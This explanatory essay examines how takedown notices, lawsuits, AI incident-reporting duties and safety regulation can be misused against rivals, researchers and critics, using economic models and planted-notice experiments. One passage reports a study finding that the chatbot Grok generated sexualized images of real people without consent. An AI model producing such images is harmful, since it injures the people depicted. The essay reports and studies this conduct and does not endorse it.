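# How AI safety rules can be turned against competitors, researchers and critics

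## What the AI rules require and how a rule can be misused

AI safety rules are laws and policies that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence systems can do. Many of them let outsiders report incidents, demand that a website remove something, or take similar action, and a person can use that power to hurt a competitor, a researcher or a critic. A copyright case from 2026 shows how much a takedown request can affect. On March 31, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published source code for its programming assistant, Claude Code, and people copied it onto the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic's lawyers sent a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders), many of which held only copies of code that Anthropic had chosen to make public. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to *The Claude Code leak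 that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said the company had not meant to affect the other repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that has nothing to do with AI safety. It matters here because people have had nearly three decades to misuse it. The AI rules are so new that there is little record of their misuse, and much of what anyone can say about them comes from comparing them with older tools.

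### Three kinds of AI rule

A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about a dangerous event or risk involving an AI model. California's governor signed the first US law of this kind for the most advanced models, Senate Bill 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A critical safety incident could be, for example, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The law also lets "a member of the public" report incidents, according to the copy of its text in the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January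 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. In the European Union, the AI Act has required makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, *Article 89* of the Act has also let firms that build products on someone else's model complain about the model's maker.

Provenance rules require AI-made content to carry a label or mark that shows where it came from. The mark may be a watermark, a hidden signal in text, images or sound that identifies the system that made them. China's labeling rules took effect in September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later moved the start date to August 2, 2026, the date the EU AI Act originally set for its own marking duties. Related laws cover digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. The US TAKE IT DOWN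 Act, signed in May 2025, uses a complaint system much like the one for copyright, but with a shorter deadline. Platforms have 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, once the person shown complains that they never agreed to its publication.

The last kind, the model restriction, limits who may release, use, export or build on an AI model. Governments impose some of these restrictions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Companies impose other restrictions by contract. Several developers' terms of service forbid distillation (training one model on another's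 outputs) to build a competing product. A rival stands to gain a good deal by convincing an official that a model is dangerous, or a supplier that a customer has broken its terms.

### The older tools

Section 512 of the DMCA offers a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for those who follow a set procedure, to companies that host other people's material. Without it, by GitHub's account, a single claim of infringement could cost a host up to $150,000. No host has to obey a takedown notice, but a host that ignores one risks losing the protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide for the public, sets out the steps:

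1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the host a notice. It identifies the work and the location of the copy, and it includes a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized.
2. The host removes the material "expeditiously".
3. The host tells the person who posted it.
4. The poster may send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking the host to restore the material. The poster must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The poster must also give a name, address and telephone number, and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court.
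5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender, waits at least ten and at most fourteen business days, and then restores the material, unless the sender has meanwhile sued the poster.

No judge is involved in these steps unless the sender sues. The law professor Loren (2011) pointed out that nobody neutral assesses the claim and that the safe harbor gives hosts a strong reason to comply automatically. A host loses very little by deleting a lawful file but may lose its protection by leaving up an infringing one. This predictably leads to over-removal, where hosts remove lawful material because that is safer than checking it. GitHub acknowledges in its policy that its staff check whether a notice meets the legal form and leave the merits to the two parties.

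The sender also takes less risk than the poster. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright owner, and needs just a good-faith belief that the material infringes. To contest the notice, the poster must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and give a home address to someone who may be hostile, which is a lot to ask of an anonymous critic. Hosts must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, so a person who receives several notices can lose their account as well as the files named.

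A host's own policies can widen the effect of a takedown notice. When a GitHub project has more than 100 copies, a sender who has looked at some of them and declares that "all or most" infringe can get the whole network disabled. Anthropic's notice reached so many repositories this way. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* reports that a November 2026 notice listing four files reached 102,000 repositories in the same way.

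Critics more often face a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, which is meant to silence them through the cost of defending the suit, not its merit. The law professor George Pring and the sociologist Penelope Canan coined the term in the 1980s while studying suits against citizens who had spoken up on public matters. Suppose a company sues a blogger for defamation and demands more than the blogger could ever pay. In a US federal court the blogger normally has 21 days to respond, and so needs a lawyer at once. US courts generally leave each side to pay its own lawyers, even when the defendant wins. If the case survives the first motions, the company can demand the blogger's emails and question the blogger under oath, which takes months and a lot of money. At any point the company can offer to drop the case in return for a retraction, so it can get what it wanted even if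 its case is hopeless. Most US states now have some form of anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court dismiss such a suit early and often makes the plaintiff pay the costs.

Legal claims are often useful against a competitor because they cause delay. A patent owner who sues a rival may persuade a judge to stop the rival's sales during the case. Even without such an order, the case can last for years, while customers wonder whether the product will survive and investors hold back. The rival can ask the US patent office to cancel the patent, but the office may decline to review it, and a review takes roughly a year and a half. A copyright notice works faster. If it takes a product offline on launch day, the product stays offline for about two weeks even if the developer replies within the hour, because the host must wait ten business days before restoring it. If the sender sues in that time, the product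 can stay down during the case.

A strategic claim is a notice, report, complaint or lawsuit that someone files mainly for the effect the process will have on the target, whatever remedy they formally request. The claim may be true or false.

### Four things that people call abuse

Much of the confusion in arguments about misuse arises because people use the word "abuse" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one can make another worse. An invented market helps to distinguish them. Larkfield, a twelve-person company, publishes an open-weight speech model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Its rival Corvane is an incumbent, an established firm with a large market share.

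A **knowingly false claim** is a lie, as when a Corvane manager tells a state agency that Larkfield's model misheard a drug dose and injured a patient, knowing that no such patient exists. People also make such claims in the copyright system. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary on a Stanford legal site, reports that companies hosting material told researchers about people deliberately misusing takedowns to harass competitors and silence critics.

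A **careless claim** is wrong, but its sender has not lied. Corvane hires a contractor to hunt for stolen copies of its code, and the contractor sends a notice against every file called "decoder" without opening any of them. One of the files is Larkfield's own work. WILMap mentions a real notice, sent on behalf of the musician Usher, against a site that hosted "The Fall of the House of Usher". If Cherny's account is right, Anthropic's notice was a careless claim too, though the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called it abuse and said it was illegal. The host removes Larkfield's file whether the sender was careless or dishonest, and neither the host nor Larkfield can easily tell which, since both kinds of sender fill in the same form.

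Another misuse is the **accurate claim made to hurt a competitor**. Corvane's staff test Larkfield's model until they find that its audio lacks a label the law requires. The fault is real, but Corvane reports it in the week Larkfield is bidding for a hospital contract and doesn't report two of its own partners with the same fault. Economists call the general strategy of gaining an advantage by making competitors' business more expensive "raising rivals' costs". This misuse is the hardest of the four to judge, because the complaint also gets the public a label it is legally owed. A ban on complaints with bad motives would also block accurate reports from employees who dislike their boss. California's lawmakers set a different test for workers who report their employers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so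 an honest mistake on reasonable grounds is still protected.

A **rule written to favor a large firm** can harm a competitor without anyone filing a claim. Suppose Corvane's lobbyists persuade a legislature to make every seller of speech models buy a yearly audit costing $2 million. Corvane already pays for one, but Larkfield cannot afford it and shuts down. Bending a rule or regulator towards the interests of the firms it governs is called regulatory capture. Corvane's support for the audit does not prove capture, however, since the audit might prevent injuries that would do far more harm than the loss of Larkfield's business. Settling that would require an estimate of the rule's benefits and costs, rather than a judgment about Corvane's motives.

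Strategic claims include the lie about the patient and the well-timed report about the label. They exclude the contractor's blunder, because it was not strategic, and the audit law, because it is not a claim.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

Motives are hard to prove. The design of a rule is easier to examine, and four questions about it apply to every rule in the sections that follow:

1. Who can use it?
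2. What does using it cost them?
3. What happens to the target before anyone checks the claim?
4. Who pays for a mistake?

Section 512 is easy to misuse. Nearly everyone can use it, because nearly everyone has written or photographed something, and the work need not be registered. Sending a notice costs almost nothing, since the sender doesn't need a lawyer and the Copyright Office supplies a sample form. Hosts usually take the material down before anyone has assessed the claim, though they can choose to be more careful. When someone claims that a piece of software breaks a technical lock on copyrighted work, GitHub's lawyers and engineers review the claim first, and they leave the code up if they cannot tell who is right.

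The poster bears most of the harm from a mistaken notice. A sender owes damages only for *knowingly* misrepresenting the facts, so a careless sender owes nothing under that provision. A victim who wants to avoid federal court can go to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, but that route is narrow, according to the board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*. The victim must show that the sender actually knew the statement was false, and the sender must live in the United States. Awards cover only losses the victim can prove, up to $30,000. The board cannot order anyone to stop sending notices.

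Suing costs money, and a judge normally looks at the case before ordering anything, but the target has to pay for a defense in the meantime. Under California's new reporting law, anyone can report an AI incident to the state, but a report doesn't cause a model to be taken down. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, so a false report from a rival or a true one from a researcher might go unread.

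SB 53 can leave whistleblowers exposed to retaliation. According to LawAI, California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while fines for other violations of the act can reach $1 million. An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages. The protection generally excludes contractors, who often do safety testing for these companies, and the outside firms that evaluate models.

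## Economic models of when a false or self-serving claim pays

Economists approach misuse by asking whether it would pay someone who cared only about money. For a person deciding whether to send a notice, report or complaint, filing pays when

p·B > c + q·S

Here *p* is the chance that the claim has the effect the accuser wants, *B* is the dollar value of that effect to the accuser, *c* is the cost of preparing and sending the claim, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *S* is the size of the penalty.

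Suppose Corvane is considering a false copyright notice to take Larkfield's speech model offline in its launch week. Its managers expect a 60% chance that the host will comply, and two weeks without the rival product would be worth $20,000 to them. The notice takes $100 of staff time. They put the chance of punishment at 1% and the penalty at $50,000. The expected gain is $12,000 and the expected cost is $600 ($100 plus 1% of $50,000), so the lie pays. This table changes one value at a time.

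| Quantity | Starting value | Filing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 60% | 3% or less |
| Gain (*B*) | $20,000 | $1,000 or less |
| Filing cost (*c*) | $100 | $11,500 or more |
| Chance of punishment (*q*) | 1% | 23.8% or more |
| Penalty (*S*) | $50,000 | $1,190,000 or more |

A bigger penalty does little to deter false claims while punishment is rare. To deter Corvane, the penalty would have to grow almost 24-fold. If Corvane risked no more than $30,000, the most the Copyright Claims Board can award, the chance of punishment would have to reach about 40%.

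A filing fee also deters people with good claims. A photographer with a 90% chance of protecting a picture worth $300 expects to gain $270, so a $300 fee would deter the photographer but barely affect Corvane. Penalties for lying target abuse more precisely, provided the tribunal can tell a lie from an honest mistake. But they don't deter an accurate complaint made to hurt a competitor. There is no lie to punish, so *q* is close to zero, and the complaint pays whenever *p·B* exceeds the cost of writing it. Similarly, a contractor who would owe nothing for a mistaken notice has no financial reason to open the files before sending it.

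### The host's side

The accuser's chance of success depends largely on the host, which has its own sum to do. Removal pays when

r·F > V

where *r* is the chance that leaving the item up makes the host liable, *F* is the penalty and *V* is what the item is worth to the host. Take a penalty of $53,088, the maximum for one violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a video that earns the host $1. Dividing 1 by 53,088 gives about 0.002%, or one chance in 53,000. A host that is 99.99% sure a complaint is baseless still expects to lose $5.31 by keeping the video, so it saves money by deleting it.

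The threshold rises with the value of the item, from about 0.2% for an item worth $100 to about 9% for a customer's file worth $5,000. The host could also pay for a review, but even if a review costs $5 and is always right, the host does better to delete the $1 video unseen. For a $100 item that is probably lawful, the review is worth paying for. A host that follows this logic will check complaints against its best customers and delete other customers' material without checking. The video may be worth far more to the person who posted it, but the host's calculation leaves that value out.

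### Suits that nobody intends to take to trial

A lawsuit is more complicated than a notice because the two sides spend money in turns. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows how a plaintiff can profit from a case that both sides know is nearly hopeless. In its example, the plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim for $1,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for a 1% chance of winning, which is worth only $10, so the plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant fought it. The defendant knows this, but mounting a defense costs $200 and ignoring the suit means losing $1,000 by default, so the defendant does best to pay any demand below $200. A plaintiff who demands $180 makes a profit of $155 after the filing cost.

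In general, a plaintiff who would never go to trial files when

f < min(b, w)

that is, when the filing cost *f* is less than the defense cost *b* or the amount at stake *w*, whichever is smaller. The strength of the case doesn't appear in this condition at all. The result does rest on several assumptions. Both sides care only about money and know all the numbers, and a defendant who does nothing loses. The order of spending matters as well, as the economist Eric Rasmusen pointed out: the defendant has to pay for a defense before the plaintiff has to pay for a trial.

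The model helps explain how anti-SLAPP laws discourage weak suits. If an early motion could end the case for $30, a defendant would pay no more than $30 to settle, and a plaintiff who paid $25 to file would gain at most $5. Ordinary motions to dismiss are less reliable, because a skilled lawyer can draft a complaint that survives one. Rosenberg and Shavell also noted that courts at the time rarely punished weak suits, because a plaintiff could almost always find some arguable basis.

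Making the loser pay both sides' costs eliminates nuisance suits in the model. A plaintiff who withdrew would owe the defendant $200, so the defendant could defend the suit for free and would refuse to settle. Rosenberg and Shavell did not recommend the rule, because it also encourages suits that are likely to win, and it might increase litigation overall.

It is hard to block nuisance suits without blocking good ones. A plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 can expect $210 on average, and won't go to trial if that costs $250. This plaintiff can still get a settlement by threatening to make the defendant spend $200 on a defense. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement in advance, so that a plaintiff who never intended to go to trial would gain nothing by filing. Sichelman objected in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that this would shut out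 deserving plaintiffs too.

Large defendants that face many similar suits have defenses that a blogger sued once lacks. A firm facing 1,000 such suits could spend $20,000 once on the shared facts and $50 on each case, for an average of $70 a suit. It can also fight a few cases to earn a reputation for toughness.

The model also covers only plaintiffs who want a settlement, but an incumbent may want the suit to drag on. If Corvane would gain $1 million from Larkfield missing a hospital contract, and the two sides' legal bills totaled $400,000, Corvane could expect to lose in court, pay both bills and still profit. Loser-pays rules, which deter plaintiffs who are bluffing about going to trial, may therefore not deter Corvane.

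### Why a rival's costs are worth money

An incumbent can gain without driving a rival out of business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant firm that sets the price and many small firms that accept it. Each small firm produces until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss now in the hope of a monopoly later, raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately and doesn't require a large cash reserve.

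The strategy is sure to raise the dominant firm's profit if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a required safety test adds $10 per customer to the small firms' costs and $2 to Corvane's. If the market price rises by $6, Corvane earns an extra $4 per customer. If many customers would give up speech software rather than pay more, the price might rise by only $1, and Corvane would earn $1 less per customer.

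Salop and Scheffman listed product standards and other regulations among the possible tools, and noted that a mandatory standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Consumers usually lose from the higher price, but they can gain if the change makes the product worth more to them, as a real safety improvement might.

The model fits some AI rules badly. Hviid and Olczak observed in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional work on this strategy concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. Larkfield's $2 million audit is a fixed cost, the same for ten customers or ten thousand, so it gives Larkfield no reason to sell less. The audit requirement helps Corvane only if it drives Larkfield out or keeps new firms from starting. A rule that binds only large developers, such as New York's reporting duty, puts the direct cost on the incumbents instead.

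### Who gets the rules they want

Stigler's classic explanation of why a legislature would pass a rule that mainly helps the firms it covers, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry might want four things from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products (or help products that sell alongside its own), and fixed prices. Limits on entry are often better for the industry than cash, because cash would attract newcomers who take a share of it. His examples of such limits included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

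Stigler argues that voters let this happen because each one loses too little to bother finding out. By his figures, oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but that cost was spread over the whole country. The industry's gain was concentrated enough to make giving campaign money and organizing votes worthwhile. Stigler assumes that politicians respond to money and votes, and that voters learn about a policy only as far as doing so benefits them.

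Stigler qualified his slogan, writing that an industry rarely gets everything it wants and that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8% for the largest. He also tested his theory on when US states began licensing occupations, and called the results "not robust".

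In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out that licensing may have come first where the public most needed it, and that Stigler gave no evidence that capture happens regularly. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. A later version by the economist Sam Peltzman holds up better because its regulator weighs consumers' support against the industry's.

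Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, which argues that large technology firms will shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law, such as contract and tort. That approach would avoid some captured statutes, but it would not stop strategic claims, because nuisance suits already arise under general law.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society*, calls for caution because AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Researchers, politicians and the public all support regulating AI for safety, Metcalf notes, but rules on new technology are prone to capture. The paper describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticizes some proposed remedies. Metcalf counts only unjust enrichment as capture, so, as with Corvane's audit, showing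 that a firm profits from a rule isn't enough to show capture.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or shaping which issues get attention, as a way companies exert that influence.

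### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A weak safety rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between two companies. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a use such as health care. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one of them, both or neither. The generalist then pays for some safety and performance, the specialist adds more, and the two share the revenue, which grows with both safety and performance.

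In the paper's basic example, the companies split revenue equally, and each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. With no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.45, a level it already exceeds, and puts the duty on the specialist alone, the generalist cuts its own contribution to zero because the specialist must meet the requirement anyway. The specialist does the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. The paper's equations imply that the generalist's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.41, while the specialist's falls from 0.375 to 0.21.

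With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A minimum of 0.55 would raise safety, but one set far too high would make the companies abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs follow the same general form and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. A rule that covers only the generalist never backfires.

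Rules on both companies can help everyone. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, safety improves and both companies earn more than with no rule. Each would invest more if it could trust the other not to take advantage, and the rule lets it do so.

A developer of general-purpose models therefore has a selfish reason to argue that regulators should restrict how AI is used rather than the models themselves, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The economic model reduces safety to a single number and assumes that companies obey the rule, and its proofs cover only one generalist and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues left competition between several firms for later work, and a specialist who could switch to a safer supplier might not accept a generalist who neglected safety.

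### How often the conditions hold

These models give the threshold at which a false or self-serving claim becomes profitable, but they can't show how many people or firms are past it. Only Corvane knows what Larkfield's absence is worth to it. Many managers would refuse to lie for an expected profit of $11,400, and someone with a grudge might lie for nothing. Rosenberg and Shavell's basic model also differs from real litigation, because both sides in it agree about the odds and no case ever goes to trial.

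Cases of capture are also hard to count. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched 100 articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases. They chose articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025 when lobbying was likely to be in the news, including the final EU AI Act negotiations and a global AI summit in the UK. The count can't show what share of AI rules companies have captured.

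The chance that a host complies is easier to measure, because a researcher can post plainly lawful material, send the host a baseless complaint about it and see whether the host removes it.

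## Experiments with planted takedown notices

Researchers usually plant a false takedown notice by posting material such as a chapter of a book whose copyright has expired, then complaining that it infringes. Outsiders often can't tell whether the claim in a real notice is true, but here the researcher knows that it is false. The share of hosts that comply is therefore an estimate of *p* in the economic model above, the chance that a claim has the effect the accuser wants.

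In *Black Box Tinkering*, the law scholars Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) argued for this kind of testing after trying it on platforms in Israel. They said that companies don't disclose enough about their copyright enforcement to be held to account, so outsiders need to probe the systems themselves. They also warned that testers may breach a platform's terms of service or have to make a false sworn statement. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the research on takedowns in 2021, added that the work is slow and takes a lot of resources, which helps explain why these experiments are so few and so small.

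### Two classic texts

In one of the earliest tests, in 2003, a team at Oxford put a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a nineteenth-century defense of free speech, on two websites, one hosted by a large British internet provider and the other by a large American one. The team then complained to both providers in the name of the John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation, which does not exist. *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004) reports that the British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American provider replied with detailed questions.

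The team saw this as evidence that American law protects speakers better, since the DMCA makes a complainant follow a set procedure and European law at the time did not. That may be right, but the team never finished the American half of the test. It stopped when the provider asked for a declaration of good faith. A message in the mailing-list archive SecLists, apparently from one of the researchers, explains that continuing would have meant lying under penalty of perjury. Nobody knows whether the provider would have removed the text after receiving a signed declaration, and it had given no sign of looking at the page. The test also used only one host per country, so the difference could be due to the companies rather than the law. Erickson and Kretschmer's review says that hosts removed the text "in nearly all cases", but only one of the two did.

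Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, repeated the test with ten Dutch providers for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The text was an 1871 piece on democracy by Multatuli, the pen name of the Dutch writer Eduard Douwes Dekker. It began with the date and ended with a statement that the work was in the public domain. A "legal advisor" to an invented E.D. Dekkers society then complained from a Hotmail address. The customer who had supposedly posted the text answered no messages, because Nas wanted to see what providers would decide by themselves.

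Seven of the ten hosting companies removed the page. Yourhosting did so within three hours, and told the complainant that it normally wanted written proof but was making an exception. Active 24 wrote that it couldn't judge copyright disputes, then removed the site three days later anyway. Without being asked, iFast sent the complainant the customer's home address, date of birth, telephone number and private email address. The customer was fictional, but for a real critic writing under a pseudonym, this disclosure could be worse than losing the page.

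Two of the seven, Planet Internet and Demon, had a proper procedure and sent the complainant a questionnaire about identity and evidence. Nas returned it with a made-up address, the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new argument. Without checking the answers, both providers gave their customer a deadline to remove the page.

Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed that it had looked at the page. Freeler never dealt with the complaint. UPC doubted that the society was real, because of the Hotmail address, and asked for proof. XS4ALL's lawyer replied that Dekker had died in 1887 and that copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. XS4ALL had unusual experience, having spent years fighting a copyright claim by the Church of Scientology. Nas had also worked there until 2002 and still sat on its advisory board, though she wrote that it got the same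 treatment as the others.

The customer's silence probably raised the removal rate. Nas expected that most real customers would reply or take the material down themselves if they had enough time, but some had very little, and most never saw the full complaint. Nas wanted the law to give customers at least three working days to answer and to penalize providers for wrongful removals. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec later tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment, in which a platform had to pay when a user successfully challenged a removal.

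### Vague rules in India

In 2011 India gave hosts and search engines 36 hours to disable unlawful material after a complaint. The rules covered gambling, defamation, obscenity and much else, though not copyright, and banned anything "disparaging" or "grossly harmful" without defining either term. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent online companies, and six removed more than the law required.

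One notice went to a search engine and listed the home pages of three websites that came up in a search for "online gambling". It named no particular page and described no injury to anyone. The search engine's lawyers replied after 120 hours, well past the deadline, with a long argument that the rules did not apply to search engines. The company still removed every page of the three sites from its results, more than 2,000 pages per site.

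Two of the sites did offer gambling, so this notice was not as baseless as a copyright claim on Mill. The company removed too much, though. It also took down those sites' separate sections for games of skill such as chess, which offered no prize money, and a third site that only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. The company's lawyers evidently thought it had a good defense, but removing the pages was still safer. This fits the calculation described earlier, in which a host deletes an item worth little to it even when the legal risk is tiny.

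Because Dara complained about material that other people had already posted, three real website owners lost their place in the search results. Dara contacted all three, and the one that replied had heard nothing about the complaint before or after the removal. It asked whether Indian law had anything like the American counter-notice, but Indian law had no equivalent. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider the method unethical, but defended it by arguing that there was little other research.

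### AI-made nudes on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative recent experiment, which tested two ways of making the same complaint. The researchers used AI to make nude images of five women who don't exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the faces didn't match anyone real. They posted the images on X from ten new accounts, five posts each, then reported all 50 posts while posing as the women in them. They filed copyright claims against 25 posts and reported the other 25 through the form for X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

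X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average and about 13 for the fastest. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks it removed no images from the other group, and it did not notify or penalize the accounts that had posted them.

The copyright claims were false, because the researchers had invented the owners and chosen their addresses at random. Li and colleagues had in effect finished the test that the Oxford team abandoned, at least for one American host, and the false claims worked every time. In an early trial, X rejected a short copyright message and asked for more information, then removed the images once the researchers supplied the full legal wording. Such formal requirements will stop lazy complainants, but not people willing to lie on the form.

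X might not have removed a critic's post as readily, since these images looked like they should come down and broke X's own rules. The two groups also differed in more than the law behind them. X required official identification for the nudity reports but not for the copyright claims, which might explain some of X's lack of response to the nudity reports. The researchers also filed the copyright claims a week later, though that seems unlikely to have mattered much.

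Li and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to legal penalties, and I think that is the most likely explanation. A host that ignored a copyright notice risked losing its safe harbor. No federal law at the time required a host to remove an intimate image of an adult, so X faced no such penalty for ignoring that report.

The same weakness leaves real victims with bad choices. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman can use it against a stolen selfie but usually not against a picture that an ex-partner took or a fake that a stranger made. If she files a complaint, X passes her full name and street address to the person who posted the image. Someone with a moral right to have an image removed may therefore find that only a false complaint works. Weak removal duties can lead to false claims in this way, just as strong ones invite false claims from people who want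 to silence others.

Copyright law does not work this well everywhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of copyright notices against intimate images, found that web hosts removed only 4% of the reported addresses within 48 hours. The most frequently reported sites were small. X is a large company with lawyers and assets, and penalties are less of a deterrent to a site that expects never to pay them.

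### Hosts under the Take It Down Act

US platforms have had to meet the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline since May 19, 2026. The Act gives complaints about non-consensual intimate images the legal force they lacked under X's own policy, and it favors removal more than the copyright system does. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that platforms are not liable for removing lawful material if they acted in good faith and it reasonably appeared to be such an image. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the Act has no procedure for counter-notices or for restoring removed material.

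The new law should help real victims on large platforms, judging by the evidence from X. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Qiwei Li, who led the audit, says the harder question is "what else might come down along with it." Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, expects a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach and particularly worries about complaints against trans people, sex workers who consented to their images, and political speech.

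Nobody appears to have published a planted-notice test of these platforms yet. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* comes closest, with a check of their reporting forms. Indicator's staff looked at 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19, and by the deadline they had found some way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. They did not test whether a report leads to a removal. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to add removals under the Act to their transparency reports, which would at least show how many there are.

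The law has real abuse to address. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which the chatbot Grok had made an image. About 3% produced a sexualized picture of a real person without consent, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The paper also cites a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro of three forums where people make such images. That study found that a new US rule did not reduce the activity.

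A useful experiment would take something the Act doesn't cover, such as an ordinary news photograph of a politician, and report it as an intimate image. A critic's post is much more likely to resemble such a photograph than the pictures in the X audit.

### How far the numbers go

The samples are tiny. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each compliance rate, which assumes that the researchers picked their cases at random. They didn't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

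| Test | Complied | Range that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlert, UK and US | 1 of 2 hosts | 1% to 99% |
| Nas, Netherlands | 7 of 10 hosts | 35% to 93% |
| Dara, India | 6 of 7 companies | 42% to almost 100% |
| Li and colleagues, copyright claims on X | 25 of 25 images | 86% to 100% |

The last row makes the result look more certain than it is. X removed all the images of each woman within minutes of each other, so it probably handled them as a batch. Counting five women instead of 25 images widens the range to 48%–100%, and the data cover only one company.

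Still, even the low figures are high enough to make Corvane's false copyright notice from the earlier example profitable. The notice breaks even at a 3% chance of success. At 35%, the bottom of the Dutch range, Corvane would expect to gain $7,000 for a cost of $600.

Three of the four tests are also at least 15 years old, and some hosts have become more careful since. According to an overview of this research from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, whose writer used to handle removals at Google, many larger companies make a real effort to catch bad-faith requests. Small companies with no budget for lawyers are more likely to comply without asking questions. The overview's writer also points out that many of the studies come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and hopes to see more data from rights-holders and others harmed by online material.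 The X audit provides a little of this data.

The biggest gap in these tests is that they can't show how often other people send false notices, because the experimenters send the false notices themselves. Suppose hosts comply with 70% of false notices. If 1% of all notices are false, 7 in every 1,000 notices remove lawful material. If 30% are false, 210 do. To find out which share is closer to the truth, researchers have had to read archives of real notices.

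## Studies of real takedown notices

Lumen is a public archive of takedown notices that Google and a few other companies receive and choose to share. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) used it in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* to find out how often real notices are sound. They randomly sampled 1,826 of the 108 million requests that the archive held for May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of web addresses, and they counted each address as a separate request. A team of law students checked by hand whether each request identified a copyrighted work, whether the page listed held a copy, and whether the copying might be lawful.

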